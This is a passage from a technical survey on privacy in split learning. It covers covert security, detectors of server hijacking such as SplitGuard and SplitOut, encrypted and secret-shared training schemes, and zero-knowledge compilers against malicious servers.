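Aumann and Lindell give two stronger versions, in which a corrupted party can tell the trusted party that it wants to cheat. In the intermediate version, the trusted party then gives the cheater the honest parties' inputs, lets it choose their outputs, and announces the cheating with probability ε. The cheater must decide to cheat before it learns anything about the inputs. In the strongest version, the cheater gets nothing if the trusted party announces the cheating. The calculation above fits the strongest version, because the server gains only when nobody detects it. In the intermediate version, the server keeps the data even if it is caught, so cheating has an expected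 value of 1 − 1/2 × 3 = −1/2. With ε = 1, the strongest version is equivalent to security against malicious parties.

### Opening one of two circuits

To show that covert security can be efficient, Aumann and Lindell adapted a protocol by Andrew Yao that is secure only against semi-honest parties. In Yao's protocol, Alice writes the function as a circuit of logic gates and encrypts ("garbles") it. Bob can evaluate the garbled circuit if he has one key for each input bit, but he cannot see the values inside it. He gets the keys for his bits by oblivious transfer, so Alice does not learn his input.

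A malicious Alice could garble a circuit that computes a different function, and Bob would not notice. The covert version therefore makes her prepare two circuits.

1. Bob obtains the keys for his own input by oblivious transfer.
2. Alice sends two garbled circuits, along with commitments to the keys for her own input.
3. Bob picks one circuit at random, and Alice opens it so that he can check it.
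4. If the opened circuit is wrong, Bob declares that Alice cheated. Otherwise she sends the keys for her input to the other circuit, and he evaluates it.

Opening a circuit reveals nothing about Alice's input, because she has not yet sent any keys for it. If one of the two circuits is wrong, Bob opens it with probability 1/2, so ε is 1/2. If Alice sends ten circuits and opens nine, ε is 9/10. Without the commitments, Alice could build a circuit that computes the right function with one set of keys and the wrong function with another, and show Bob the first set whenever he checks.

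For the weakest version of the definition, the protocol takes only twice the computation and traffic of Yao's. Meeting the strongest version takes many more oblivious transfers, but Aumann and Lindell still found the protocol much more efficient than any then known for malicious parties.

Bob never accuses an honest Alice, because a correct circuit always passes his check. Alice also has to send both circuits before she knows which one he will open.

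### Looking for hijacking in the gradients

A split-learning client has no comparable check. *Verifiable Split Learning via zk-SNARKs* (2025) proposes cryptographic proofs that each side has computed correctly, but these require the server's cooperation. Detectors work without it, because they look for statistical signs of hijacking in the gradients that the client receives anyway. The 2026 survey by Liu and colleagues lists three that monitor the server: SplitGuard, the Gradients Scrutinizer and SplitOut.

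A simpler check, testing the model's accuracy, does not reliably expose a malicious server in split learning. In federated learning, a client holds the whole model and can test it on its own data. *On the Detectability of Active Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning* (2025) reports that accuracy on this data collapses when an attacking server sends out a manipulated model. A split-learning client holds only part of the model, so it can't run this test alone. If it asks the server for the accuracy, a hijacking server can train an honest model on the side and report that model's results.

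The client could also train a small classifier on its own smashed data, since layers that have learned the wrong thing should produce useless activations. Erdoğan, Küpçü and Çiçek (2022) tried this in *SplitGuard* with a server that trained on random labels. On CIFAR-10, the small classifier was right 28.3% of the time with an honest server and 28.9% with the dishonest one, so the client could not have used its accuracy to tell the two servers apart.

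#### SplitGuard: sending random labels

The hijacking loss does not use the labels of the client's task, so SplitGuard has the client occasionally give a batch random labels. An honest server's gradients for such a batch push the network away from what it has learned, so they differ from the usual gradients in direction and size. A hijacking server's gradients show no such difference. The client does not use the gradients from these batches to update its own layers.

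The client collects the gradients from fake batches in a set F and the others in a set R, which it splits at random into R₁ and R₂. Let θ be the angle between the summed gradients of two sets, and d the difference between their average lengths. The client computes

S = [θ(F, R) · d(F, R) − θ(R₁, R₂) · d(R₁, R₂)] / [d(F, R) + d(R₁, R₂)]

A tiny constant in the denominator prevents division by zero. The sigmoid function then turns 7S into a score between 0 and 1.

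Suppose the fake and regular gradients differ by 1.2 radians in angle and 0.5 in length, while the two halves of the regular gradients differ by 0.3 radians and 0.1. S is then (1.2 × 0.5 − 0.3 × 0.1)/(0.5 + 0.1) = 0.95, and the score is above 0.99. If the server ignores the labels, both pairs might differ by 0.3 radians and 0.1, which would make S 0 and the score 0.5. Erdoğan and his co-authors treated scores below 0.9 as suspicious.

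They tested four rules for turning the scores into a decision, each on 100 hijacked and 100 honest runs. Every rule detected every hijacked run in the first epoch (the first pass through the training data), but the rules differed in how often they wrongly flagged an honest server.

| Decision rule | MNIST | Clothing | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Share of first epoch before detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
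| Latest score | 1% | 9% | 20% | 90% | 2–12% |
| Average of 10 scores | 0% | 3% | 29% | 75% | 14–20% |
| Average of 20 scores | 0% | 1% | 21% | 45% | 24–33% |
| Vote between groups of scores | 0% | 0% | 2% | 11% | 55–70% |

Hard tasks cause more false alarms because a network that has not yet learned the classes reacts similarly to true and random labels. The client can wait for clearer scores, but this gives the server more time to attack. On CIFAR-100, the voting rule took 65% of the first epoch, or about 500 batches. By then, the attacker's reconstructions still lacked the distinguishing features of the original pictures.

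SplitGuard adds little overhead for the client. An epoch on CIFAR-10 took 24.2 seconds with it and 19.7 seconds without it. The server's layers learn from the random labels, but this did not consistently reduce the finished model's accuracy.

#### The Gradients Scrutinizer: comparing classes

*Focusing on Pinocchio's Nose* (Fu, Ma and colleagues, 2023) proposes Gradients Scrutinizer, a detector designed not to interfere with training. It relies on the tendency of records of the same class to receive similar gradients when a network learns to classify, which also lets a curious server infer labels. If the server hijacks training, a record's class should affect its gradient much less.

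The client measures the similarity of two gradients by the cosine of the angle between them. For (3, 4) and (6, 8), which point the same way, it is 1. For (3, 4) and (4, −3), which are perpendicular, it is 0. In each step, the client compares all pairs of gradients in the batch and sorts the results into pairs with the same label and pairs with different labels. It then combines three measures into a score:

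- the gap between the average similarity within classes and across classes, which should be large in honest training;
- the overlap between the two ranges of similarities, which should be small;
- how erratically the averages move from step to step, because training against a discriminator is less stable than ordinary training.

The client starts checking at step 50 and decides from ten scores. In tests on digits, CIFAR-10, celebrity faces and the large photo collection ImageNet, the Scrutinizer flagged the server at step 59, the earliest step possible, when the server's reconstructions were still meaningless. It also worked with split federated learning and with four different cuts. Its scores were less reliable with batches of 16 records instead of 64, and on a version of MNIST with uneven classes.

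These results are harder to interpret than SplitGuard's, because Fu and colleagues show how the scores change during honest and hijacked training but do not report how often an honest server would trigger an alarm. They tuned the detector on pictures of clothing, using the hardest of their own attacks, and then used the same settings for the other datasets.

They also offer a proof that hijacking gives every class the same average gradient, because the hijacking loss contains no labels. This does not follow, because the loss depends on the activations, which can differ between classes. For example, if a server used the loss (z − 20)² to pull every activation z towards 20, records of one class with z = 6 would receive a gradient of −28, and records of another class with z = 12 would receive −16. The evidence for the Scrutinizer therefore comes from the experiments.

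#### SplitOut: comparing with honest gradients

A client can also learn for itself what honest gradients look like. *SplitOut* (Erdoğan, Tekşen and colleagues, 2023) proposes that the client first train the entire network alone, briefly and on a small part of its data, with its own stand-in for the server's layers. The client records the gradients that its first layers receive. When real training starts, it compares the server's gradients with this record.

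For the comparison, the client uses the local outlier factor, a standard method that measures how crowded a point's surroundings are compared with those of its nearest neighbours. If honest gradients typically lie 1.5 units from their neighbours, a new gradient at the same distance from its neighbours scores about 1, while one 9 units away scores about 6 and counts as an outlier. The client raises the alarm when most of the last ten gradients are outliers. The method's only setting is the number of neighbours, and the best choice in the tests was one fewer than the number of recorded gradients.

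Training alone on 1% of its data took the client nine batches on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST and seven on the CIFAR datasets. The table gives the results of 100 runs of each kind.

| | MNIST | Clothing | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hijacking caught | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Backdoor attack by Yu and colleagues caught | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Hijacking mixed with the agreed task caught | 100% | 98% | 98% | 100% |
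| Honest servers accused | 0% | 0% | 2% | 14% |

SplitOut caught pure hijacking about 1% of the way into the first epoch. It could not have done so sooner, because its vote needs ten gradients and ten batches are about 1% of an epoch on these datasets. When the server mixed the two losses, detection took up to 6% of the epoch.

Without the vote, when the client judged each gradient by itself, it accused 98% of honest servers on both CIFAR datasets. Extra data for the solo training helped only in large amounts. On CIFAR-100, using 10% of the data raised the false alarm rate to 41%, and the rate fell to zero only with 50%.

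SplitOut needs a client that can run the whole network for at least a few batches and knows roughly what the server's layers look like. In one test, the client's stand-in had four blocks of layers and the real network had six. The client still caught every attack, but it used 75% of its data to train alone and accused 4% of honest servers on CIFAR-10 and 6% on CIFAR-100.

A hospital with its own graphics processors could meet these conditions. A client that uses split learning to fine-tune a large language model usually cannot, because it lacks the memory to hold the model or the owner will not share the model. The experiments with all three detectors used only image classification datasets, so they do not show how well detection works for text.

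### How much an alarm tells the client

A detector that catches every attack can still be wrong most of the time when it raises an alarm. Suppose 10,000 clients use SplitOut with 1% of their data on a task like CIFAR-100, and 1 server in 100 hijacks the training. The 100 hijacking servers cause 100 alarms. The 9,900 honest servers cause 14% × 9,900 = 1,386. By Bayes' rule, the probability that a server is cheating when the alarm goes off is

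0.01 × 1 / (0.01 × 1 + 0.99 × 0.14) ≈ 0.067

So only about 7% of the alarms are right. On CIFAR-10, where 2% of honest servers trigger an alarm, 34% of alarms are right. If half of all servers cheated, 88% would be right even on CIFAR-100. To interpret an alarm, a client therefore has to judge how likely the operator was to cheat.

A detector setting that raises no false alarms in 100 honest runs could still have a false-alarm rate as high as 3%. At that rate, if 1 server in 100 cheats, three out of four alarms would be false.

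After an alarm, the client could start again and see whether the alarm recurs. If false alarms were independent, 2% of honest servers on CIFAR-100 would trigger two in a row, and 34% of double alarms would be correct. But false alarms are probably not independent, because the client uses the same data each time. Restarting also sends another ten batches to a server that may be malicious.

The absence of an alarm is more informative. SplitOut missed at most 2% of the attacks in the table above, so a client that sees no alarm can be fairly confident that the server is not running any of them.

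False alarms may be acceptable for clients with very sensitive data. A client that stops at every alarm will sometimes abandon an honest server and have to find another, but it will also stop a hijacker hundreds of steps before the attack produces recognisable pictures. The server still keeps the smashed data of the first ten batches, or 640 records, and can try a passive attack on them.

### Does this amount to covert security?

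Covert security is a property of the whole protocol, and split learning with a detector lacks it for several reasons. Detection rates of 98% or 100% are therefore not deterrence factors of 0.98 or 1.

#### Servers that do not cheat

Aumann and Lindell prove that a protocol with covert security is also secure against semi-honest parties, as long as ε is not negligible. A semi-honest party follows the protocol, so detection accuracy means that it is practically never accused of cheating. The inequality then makes the difference between the real world and the ideal one practically zero as well.

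Ordinary split learning fails this test if the server should learn nothing from the protocol. In the earlier example with two-number records, every simulator was off by at least 0.475 for one of the two batches. With ε = 1/2, the client would therefore have to accuse the server in about 24% of runs even though the server had followed every step. None of the detectors changes the smashed data, so making them more accurate cannot close this gap.

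In practice, passive attacks therefore go undetected. Liu and colleagues note that they evade defences that look for anomalies in the gradients, and Cihangiroglu and colleagues single out one such attack, SDAR, as a critical risk.

One could instead define the trusted party so that it gives the server the smashed data of an honest training run. The client would then accept passive leakage and rely on the detector only to prevent deviations. A detector could in principle meet this weaker goal, but nobody has proved that one does.

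#### Attacks that nobody has tried

Experiments on a handful of known attacks do not establish covert security, whose definition covers every efficient strategy. SplitGuard caught every hijacked run in its designers' tests, but Fu and colleagues later showed that a server that knew about SplitGuard could defeat it. Fu and colleagues also designed four attacks to evade their own detector, Scrutinizer, which caught them all. This is better evidence than a test against attacks not designed to evade the detector, but it still depends on how inventive the designers were. The papers on the three detectors do not test SIA, a later hijacking attack that Liu and colleagues designed to be less conspicuous.

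A server can also wait before it attacks. Erdoğan, Tekşen and colleagues tested this in 50 runs, all with the hijacking starting in the second epoch. When the client used honest gradients from the first epoch of solo training on 1% of its data, SplitOut flagged every attack but also every honest run. Gradients change as the network learns, so honest ones from the second epoch looked like outliers. When the client used half of its data for the solo training, SplitOut caught every attack without a false alarm. When the client used all of its data, SplitOut missed 22% of the attacks.

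With little data, honest gradients from a second epoch of solo training worked better. Using 1% of the data, SplitOut caught 96% of the attacks with no false alarms. A client could therefore keep training its stand-in alongside the real network, but it would do more and more of the work it wanted to hand over to the server. The experiments include no attack that begins after the second epoch.

#### Accusations that the client cannot prove

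A false accusation rate of 14% is far from negligible, so SplitOut does not meet the detection accuracy requirement on CIFAR-100. An operator accused of hijacking could answer that the test also flags one honest server in seven, which is the excuse Aumann and Lindell wanted to rule out.

Even a perfectly accurate alarm would convince only the client. The client computes it from gradients on its own machine, and an outsider cannot tell whether the server sent those gradients or the client made them up. The original covert model has the same weakness. Kolesnikov and Malozemoff (2015), in *Public Verifiability in the Covert Model (Almost) for Free*, consider this a serious drawback because it rules out covert protocols in many practical settings.

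Asharov and Orlandi proposed a remedy in *Calling out Cheaters* (2012), where an honest party that detects cheating also obtains a certificate that anyone can check. They expect the fear of public humiliation or legal consequences to deter cheating far more than detection by one party would, so that a small ε, which is easier to achieve, would be enough. The certificates must also be impossible to forge, a property that *MPC-Friendly Commitments for Publicly Verifiable Covert Security* (2021) calls defamation freeness. Digital signatures provide part of this protection, because only the accused party could have signed its own messages.

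A split-learning server could sign its gradients too. The client could then prove which gradients it had received, but an outsider would need the client's private records and layers to judge whether those gradients were wrong. Even then, the detector would give only statistical grounds for suspicion, whereas checking an opened circuit shows definitively whether it is correct.

Deterrence also requires that a server lose something when clients catch it. According to *Financially Backed Covert Security* (Faust, Hazay et al., 2022), covert security works well when the parties know each other's identities and care about their reputations. A hospital that trains with a well-known cloud company is in this position. But if the operator is unknown and the client responds to an alarm only by leaving, the operator loses almost nothing and can try the next client. In the formula for deterrence, L is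 then close to zero, so hijacking is worthwhile for the operator unless ε is close to 1.

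## What can be proved against a semi-honest server?

Detectors don't catch a server that follows every step, so the client has to hide the smashed data from it. It may then be possible to prove that the server learns nothing. Researchers have tried this with homomorphic encryption, which lets a single server compute on numbers it cannot read, and with function secret sharing, which divides the work between two servers so that neither can read the numbers on its own.

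### Computing on encrypted numbers

With homomorphic encryption, anyone can calculate with encrypted numbers, but only the holder of the secret key can read the result. If a client encrypts 3 and 4, a server can combine the two ciphertexts (encrypted numbers) into a ciphertext of 7 without learning any of the three numbers. The split-learning systems described here use a scheme called CKKS, which encrypts long lists of numbers at once and gives approximate results. CKKS can only add and multiply, so other operations need a substitute, such as a polynomial in place of ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero. Each multiplication also uses up some of a ciphertext's capacity. When the capacity runs out, the server must refresh the ciphertext with a slow procedure called bootstrapping, or the client must decrypt it and encrypt the result again.

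Every encryption includes fresh randomness, so a server can no longer spot duplicate records by comparing encrypted rows. The proofs rely on security against chosen-plaintext attacks (CPA security), which means that an attacker who can encrypt any message they like still cannot tell encryptions of two different messages apart noticeably better than by guessing.

### Encrypted activations, readable gradients

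In *Split Ways*, Khan, Nguyen and Michalas (2023) encrypted the smashed data of a U-shaped network that sorts heartbeats into five types. The client ran two convolutional layers and the final softmax, which turns scores into probabilities. The server ran a single linear layer in between, because a linear layer needs only additions and multiplications, which can be done on encrypted data.

With the best encryption settings, accuracy was 85.4%, compared with 88.1% without encryption. One pass through 13,245 heartbeats took over four hours and 4.5 terabytes of traffic, compared with 8.6 seconds and 33 megabytes without encryption. Smaller settings cut the time to 84 minutes, but accuracy fell to 23%, barely better than guessing among five types.

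This is the protocol in which the client sent two unencrypted gradients that together revealed the activations. Khan and colleagues chose this design to keep the server's weights unencrypted and stop encrypted multiplications from accumulating, and they acknowledge the leak in the paper.

The server can also learn the labels. Its output goes straight into the softmax, so with the usual cross-entropy loss, the gradient the client sends back is negative only in the entry for the correct class.

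#### A proof about someone else

One of the earlier encrypted schemes does contain a limited proof, although Kanpak and colleagues remarked that those schemes had no formal definition or proof. In *A More Secure Split*, Khan, Nguyen and Michalas (2023) added digital signatures and timestamps to the protocol and offered a proof under the "malicious threat model". The adversary in this proof can intercept and alter messages between client and server but colludes with neither. The proof shows that this adversary cannot understand the messages or change them unnoticed, which is roughly what any encrypted internet connection provides. The proof does not cover the server, which decrypts the gradients with its own key and can still compute the activations from them.

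#### A repair that appears to reopen the leak

In the repaired protocol that Nguyen and colleagues proposed, the client sends only the gradient for the server's output. The server multiplies it by the encrypted activations to update its weights, which encrypts the weights too. Encrypted weights allow only a limited amount of computation, so the server adds noise that only it knows and sends them to the client. The client decrypts and returns them, and the server subtracts the noise.

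The new protocol used fewer resources. One pass took 2.3 hours and 240 gigabytes, and accuracy was 83.5%. With batches of 64 heartbeats instead of four, a pass took only 16 minutes, but accuracy fell to 62%. The server still had just one layer, a limitation Khan and Michalas also point out. Nguyen and colleagues concede that keeping most of the network on the client goes against the purpose of split learning.

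The published algorithm reveals the remaining gradient unencrypted, so the server can still read the labels from it. The server also gets its weights back in plaintext after every batch, so it can compare the old and new weights.

Suppose a batch contains one heartbeat, one of its activations is 5, the gradient for one type is −0.4, and the step size is 0.001. The weight that connects the two rises by 0.001 × 0.4 × 5 = 0.002. The server knows the step size, the gradient and the rise, so it can divide 0.002 by 0.001 × 0.4 to recover the activation, 5.

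With several records in a batch, the server has to solve a system of linear equations, which is generally possible when there are fewer records than classes. The most accurate runs used four records and five classes. CKKS's approximate arithmetic would add some error to the result. Nguyen and colleagues did not test this attack, but anyone building a simulator for the protocol would have noticed the problem, because the simulator would have to produce the readable weights without the data.

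A server willing to deviate from the protocol would not need the arithmetic, because it could ask the client to decrypt the activations instead of the weights. *HE-OFT* (2026) proves that a related weakness makes a federated fine-tuning scheme insecure against a malicious server.

### CURE's theorem

In CURE, Kanpak and colleagues reversed the usual roles. The server stores the samples and runs the first layers, while the client holds the labels and runs the last layers. One of their examples is a research group that stores genomes with a cloud provider but keeps secret which people have autism.

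1. The client creates a pair of keys and gives the server the public one. The server uses it to encrypt its own starting weights.
2. The server runs its layers on the samples with the encrypted weights and sends the encrypted output to the client.
3. The client decrypts the output, finishes the prediction, computes the loss from the labels and updates its own layers.
4. The client encrypts the gradient at the cut and sends it to the server.
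5. The server updates its weights without decrypting them.

The server never receives a readable number that depends on the labels. After the first update, it cannot even read its own weights.

The ideal functionality is a trusted party that carries out the same training. It receives a description of the layers from both sides, the samples from whoever holds them, and the labels from the client. It draws the starting weights and sends the client the output of the server's layers in each round. The server receives nothing. According to the theorem, CURE realises this functionality against a semi-honest server if the encryption is CPA-secure.

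#### Replacing ciphertexts with junk

The simulator for the server has only the server's inputs. To simulate the gradients, it encrypts random numbers unrelated to the data. It does the same for the samples if the client encrypted them.

Kanpak and colleagues sketch a hybrid argument to show that nobody can tell this view from the real one. They replace the ciphertexts that the server receives with encryptions of junk, one at a time, from last to first. Each replacement changes a single ciphertext, so anyone who could tell apart the sequences before and after it could tell a real encryption from an encryption of junk, which CPA security rules out. The small differences that remain add up, but the total stays negligible. If there are a million ciphertexts and each replacement changes an observer's chance of success by at most one in a trillion, replacing them all changes it by at most one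 in a million.

In plain split learning, the simulator failed because it had to make up activations that depended on the client's records, but here it can encrypt any values instead. The proof does not depend on the network's architecture, the depth of the cut or the server's auxiliary data, so it also covers attacks that nobody has invented yet.

The sketch needs one repair, because the server draws its own starting weights in the protocol, but the trusted party draws them in the functionality. An observer who sees the server's starting weights and the client's first decrypted output can check whether the two are consistent. They are in the real protocol, but generally not in the simulation. Goldreich's example of the random string fails the definition for the same reason. The proof can fix this by treating the starting weights as an input that the server gives to the trusted party, and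 having the simulator encrypt those weights instead of junk.

#### What the theorem covers

If the server stores the samples unencrypted, the theorem guarantees privacy only for the labels. That may suit the research group with the genomes, but not a hospital that wants to hide its X-rays or a company that wants to hide its documents. Those clients would have to encrypt their samples before uploading them, which CURE allows.

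The theorem is also limited to training. Kanpak and colleagues exclude attacks by people who query the finished model and leave malicious servers to future work.

### What the encryption costs

CURE loses little accuracy. On LeNet, a small network for recognising handwritten digits, accuracy was 98.76%, compared with 98.95% without encryption. The largest loss among the four networks tested was 0.9 percentage points. The polynomial that replaces ReLU and the approximate arithmetic cause these losses. The figures come from a simulation in which Kanpak and colleagues trained without encryption and added noise of the size they had measured in encrypted operations.

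The time depends on how many layers run under encryption. The table gives the results for LeNet. The server had 40 processor cores, and the client was a laptop.

| Last layer on the server | Time to process one image | Client's computing time, compared with training alone unencrypted |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.198 seconds | not reported |
| 3 | 0.745 seconds | 67% |
| 5 | 2.067 seconds | 35% |
| 7 | 2.987 seconds | 21% |
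| 9 (whole network) | 3.214 seconds | 10% |

A deeper cut saves the client work but makes training slower. The accuracy figures are for a cut after layer 2, where the client needs 61% more computing time than it would to train the whole network itself, because it must encrypt and decrypt so much data. The paper therefore does not show that the same run can be both accurate and worthwhile for the client. At that cut, the client mainly saves storage, since the server can hold its samples.

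Earlier encrypted training was much slower. On a larger heartbeat dataset and a six-core server, CURE took 5.3 hours per pass with one encrypted layer and 18.9 hours with the whole network encrypted. An earlier system by Khan and colleagues took 20.2 hours. For a simple digit network on 40 cores, Kanpak and colleagues report 3.2 hours per pass with one encrypted layer. At their reported time per image, 60,000 images would take about 25 hours, so they presumably processed several images together to get the shorter time.

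Encrypted computation is still far too slow for modern networks. Kanpak and colleagues estimate that a single prediction with an encrypted ResNet-20, the network that SDAR attacked, would take 22 minutes. At that speed, running the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10 through the network once, one after another, would take more than two years, not including any training.

### Sharing the work between two servers

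Function secret sharing avoids most of this overhead. The client adds a random number, called a mask, to each activation and gives the result to two servers. Neither server knows the mask, so neither knows the activation.

Suppose activations and masks are whole numbers from 0 to 4, and sums wrap around, so that 4 + 2 = 1. If the client has the activation 0 and picks the mask 2, it publishes their sum, 2. If all masks are equally likely, then all published numbers are equally likely, whatever the activation is.

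Suppose the servers should compute whether the activation is zero without learning the answer. The activation is zero exactly when the published number equals the mask, which is 2 here. The function to compute is therefore 1 at 2 and 0 elsewhere, so anyone who saw it would learn the mask. To hide it, the client splits the function into two tables of random digits that add up to the function's values when only the last digit of each sum is kept.

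| Published number | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Server A's table | 7 | 3 | 9 | 0 | 4 |
| Server B's table | 3 | 7 | 2 | 0 | 6 |
| Last digit of the sum | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Each server looks up the entry for 2. Server A gets 9 and server B gets 2. Their sum is 11, and its last digit, 1, is the answer. Neither server can learn the answer from its own digit, but the servers can continue calculating with the two digits. For 32-bit numbers, each table would need over four billion entries, so real schemes use short keys from which a server can compute the entry it needs. A similar comparison test handles ReLU, and the servers multiply using random numbers prepared in advance.

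#### The added assumption

If the two servers combine their tables, they see that the 1 belongs to the number 2. They then know the mask and can subtract it to get the activation. The scheme therefore protects the client only if the servers do not collude.

*Make Split, not Hijack* (Khan, Budzys and Michalas, 2024), which introduced function secret sharing to split learning, assumes that independent operators host the two servers. It calls this assumption realistic and in line with other work on two-party computation. The assumption is demanding for a client that rents computing power, because the client needs a second company that is willing to take part and has no reason to collude with the first. The client also cannot verify that the servers are not colluding, since they could exchange their keys in private without changing any message that the client sees.

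#### Accuracy and time

In the 2024 scheme, the client runs the convolutional layers without protection on its own machine, and the two servers run the last layers. Both servers receive the labels. On handwritten digits, the best runs reached 97.3% accuracy and ten passes took between 161 and 220 minutes, compared with 99.3% and 1.4 minutes for ordinary split learning.

In *Split Happens*, Khan, Budzys and Michalas (2025) switched to the U-shaped form, which keeps the labels with the client. They compared their system with unprotected training and with AriaNN, an earlier system that secret-shares the whole network. The table gives the results for the smaller of their two networks.

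| | Unprotected, U-shaped | *Split Happens* | AriaNN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on digits | 99.3% | 97.2% | 97.0% |
| Accuracy on clothing | 89.7% | 79.2% | 74.4% |
| Accuracy on CIFAR | 65.8% | 45.8% | 65.6% |
| Training time on digits | 1.4 minutes | 171 minutes | 1,191 minutes |
| Training time on CIFAR | 1.2 minutes | 570 minutes | 2,234 minutes |

On digits, protected training took about 120 times as long as unprotected training. The encrypted heartbeat networks took roughly 950 to 1,750 times as long, although they were different networks on a different machine. On CIFAR, the protected version lost 20 percentage points of accuracy. Khan and colleagues attribute such losses to the more complex data, but AriaNN, which also uses function secret sharing, lost almost nothing on the same data, so the cause must be something specific to the split version.

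#### How much of this is proved

The 2025 paper includes security arguments against label inference and input reconstruction attacks. Both assume that the client's mask hides the numbers it covers, and the argument about labels requires only that the mask be "sufficiently large". But a large mask can still leak information. If a client adds 1,000 to the activations 5 and 8, the server receives 1,005 and 1,008 and can compute that they differ by 3. A mask hides a number completely only if every mask value is equally likely and the client uses the mask once, as in the toy example.

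Proper function secret sharing meets both conditions, so the weakness is probably in the argument, not the scheme. A standard proof against one semi-honest server looks feasible for the U-shaped version. The simulator would send random numbers in place of the masked activations and a key for another function in place of the real key. The 2025 paper does not define a functionality or construct such a simulator. For the 2024 scheme, the functionality would also have to give the servers the labels and the final predictions, because the servers see both.

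### Does secret sharing prevent hijacking?

The title of the 2024 paper claims protection against hijacking, and the paper's main proposition states that a semi-honest adversary controlling one of the two servers cannot hijack the training. But hijacking requires false gradients, which a semi-honest server never sends. So, read literally, the proposition holds for every protocol, including the plain split learning that Pasquini and colleagues hijacked.

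The proof uses a game in which the adversary names two functions, receives one server's key for one of them and must identify which function the key belongs to. A single key hides its function, so the adversary can do no better than guess. Khan and colleagues then argue that a hijacker would have to understand the server's part of the network, which the key hides. But the attack replaces that part with a discriminator, so the hijacker does not need to understand it.

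The paper's threat model also assumes that the adversary has similar data but does not know the client's architecture or the network's task. Ignorance of the task is hard to reconcile with the scheme, because both servers receive the labels. A server that sees ten labels and the predictions for a batch of digits can learn a good deal about the task. Not knowing the architecture or the task would not stop a hijacker, since the original attack works without knowing them. The proof does not use the assumption of ignorance, because the adversary in the game chooses both functions.

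The mask makes hijacking harder. A hijacker needs the client's activations to train its discriminator, and it must feed them to its decoder to recover the records, but a single corrupted server sees only random numbers. This is a good reason to expect the known attack to fail, but the proposition does not prove that it will, because it assumes an adversary that always follows the protocol.

One server can still change the gradient the client uses, because the client receives it as two shares and adds them. In the toy network from the first section, the correct gradient was −2, and the servers might hold it as 5 and −7. If the first server sends 9 instead of 5, the client gets +2 and moves its parameter in the wrong direction. The server can do this without knowing the activation, the mask or the other server's share.

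## What would security against a malicious server require?

A server that cannot read the client's data can still send the client a false gradient, so besides hiding its data, the client needs a way to make the server follow the protocol. Cryptographers have had a general method for this since the 1980s, when Goldreich, Micali and Wigderson showed how to turn a protocol that is secure against semi-honest parties into one that is secure against malicious parties. The method is called a compiler because it translates one protocol into another.

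### Forcing a party to follow the protocol

The compiler uses zero-knowledge proofs, which convince someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. For example, Alice could prove to Bob that the number in her commitment is even, and he would learn nothing more about the number.

Goldreich lists three things that a malicious party can do and a semi-honest party cannot, and the compiler has a phase for each. A malicious party can start from a different input, choose its supposedly random numbers, and send messages other than the prescribed ones.

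1. Each party commits to its input and proves that it knows the committed value. Nobody can stop a party from choosing a different input, but the party has to choose it without knowing the other party's.
2. The parties toss coins together to produce each party's random numbers. This works like the coin toss with a commitment described earlier, except that only Bob learns the results of his tosses and Alice gets just a commitment to them.
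3. The parties run the original protocol. With every message, the sender proves that the protocol prescribes exactly this message, given the sender's committed input, its committed random numbers and the messages it has received.

If a proof fails, the other party stops. In the oblivious transfer protocol described earlier, Bob cheated by producing both of his values from starting values he had chosen. After compilation, he has to prove that the value for the bit he should not learn comes from the jointly tossed coins, so he no longer knows its inverse.

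Goldreich proves that the method works for every two-party functionality if suitable trapdoor functions exist. He presents this as a result about what is possible in principle and advises against using the general construction in practice.

Applied to split learning, the compiler would make the server commit to its parameters and prove every gradient. In the toy network from the first section, the server commits to b = 0.5, and the client sends z = 6 with the label 5. The server returns the gradient −2 and proves that it knows a committed b for which

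2(6b − 5)b = −2

The server also commits to its updated parameter, b′ = 0.74, and proves that b′ = b − 0.01 · 2(6b − 5) · 6. The client learns neither b nor b′ from the proofs.

These proofs would force a hijacking server to behave like a semi-honest one. But the compiler preserves whatever the original protocol leaks, and its guarantee holds only if that protocol is already secure against semi-honest parties, which plain split learning is not. A server running SDAR, the passive attack by Zhu and colleagues, sends only correct gradients, so it would pass every check and still reconstruct the client's images.

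### What the trusted party has to fix

The proofs also do not restrict what the server commits to. A malicious party may enter any input in the ideal world, so the server can choose everything that counts as its input.

Kanpak and colleagues define such a functionality for CURE, their encrypted system. The server gives the trusted party its forward pass and its update rule. This is harmless in their theorem, which covers only a semi-honest server. If the same functionality were used to define security against malicious servers, a server could submit any layers and any update rule. It would still learn nothing, because the trusted party gives it no output, but the protocol would count as secure even if the client ended up with a useless model.

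The consequences are worse if the trusted party sends the server the smashed data. The server can then submit a discriminator as its layers and the hijacking loss as its loss. The trusted party carries out the attack for the server, so a protocol that allows hijacking meets the definition. This argument is not a published theorem. It applies the standard definition to split learning and follows directly from the rule that a malicious party chooses its own input.

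A useful functionality must therefore take these choices away from the server.

| If the server chooses | In the ideal world it could |
|---|---|
| The loss | Reward smashed data that its own decoder can read |
| The architecture | Put a discriminator in place of the agreed layers |
| The update rule | Copy the smashed data into its parameters, if it gets these back |
| The starting weights | Pick weights whose correct gradients push the client's layers in a harmful direction |
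| The number of steps | Keep training until its reconstructions are good enough |

The starting weights are the easiest to overlook. Suppose the toy server wants to send +2 instead of −2, so that the client moves its parameter the wrong way. If the server had started with b = 1, it would have predicted 6, and the correct gradient would have been 2 × (6 − 5) × 1 = 2. A server that is free to choose its starting weight can therefore send +2 with a valid proof that the gradient is correct.

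A fixed loss and architecture still limit the server. No value of b produces a gradient below about −2.08, so the server could not justify the gradient of −28 that it would need to pull z towards 20 in the hijacking example. But a real server chooses millions of parameters, so it could justify a much wider range of gradients.

For a new network, the client and the server can toss coins together and derive the starting weights from them. The second phase of the compiler does this so that only the server learns the weights. A pre-trained language model is harder, because its owner has to supply the weights. Goldreich notes that input substitution can be prevented when the other party can verify the inputs, since a party can then only join with its correct input or stay away. If the owner has published a fingerprint of the model, the client could demand a proof that the server started from that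 model. The fingerprint would not show that the model is harmless, because the owner may have planted a backdoor before publishing the fingerprint.

### Proving each gradient

*Verifiable Split Learning via zk-SNARKs* applies zero-knowledge proofs to split learning. A zk-SNARK is a zero-knowledge proof that is short, quick to check and sent as a single message. In the scheme, the client and the server both attach these proofs to what they send, and the recipient discards any message whose proof fails.

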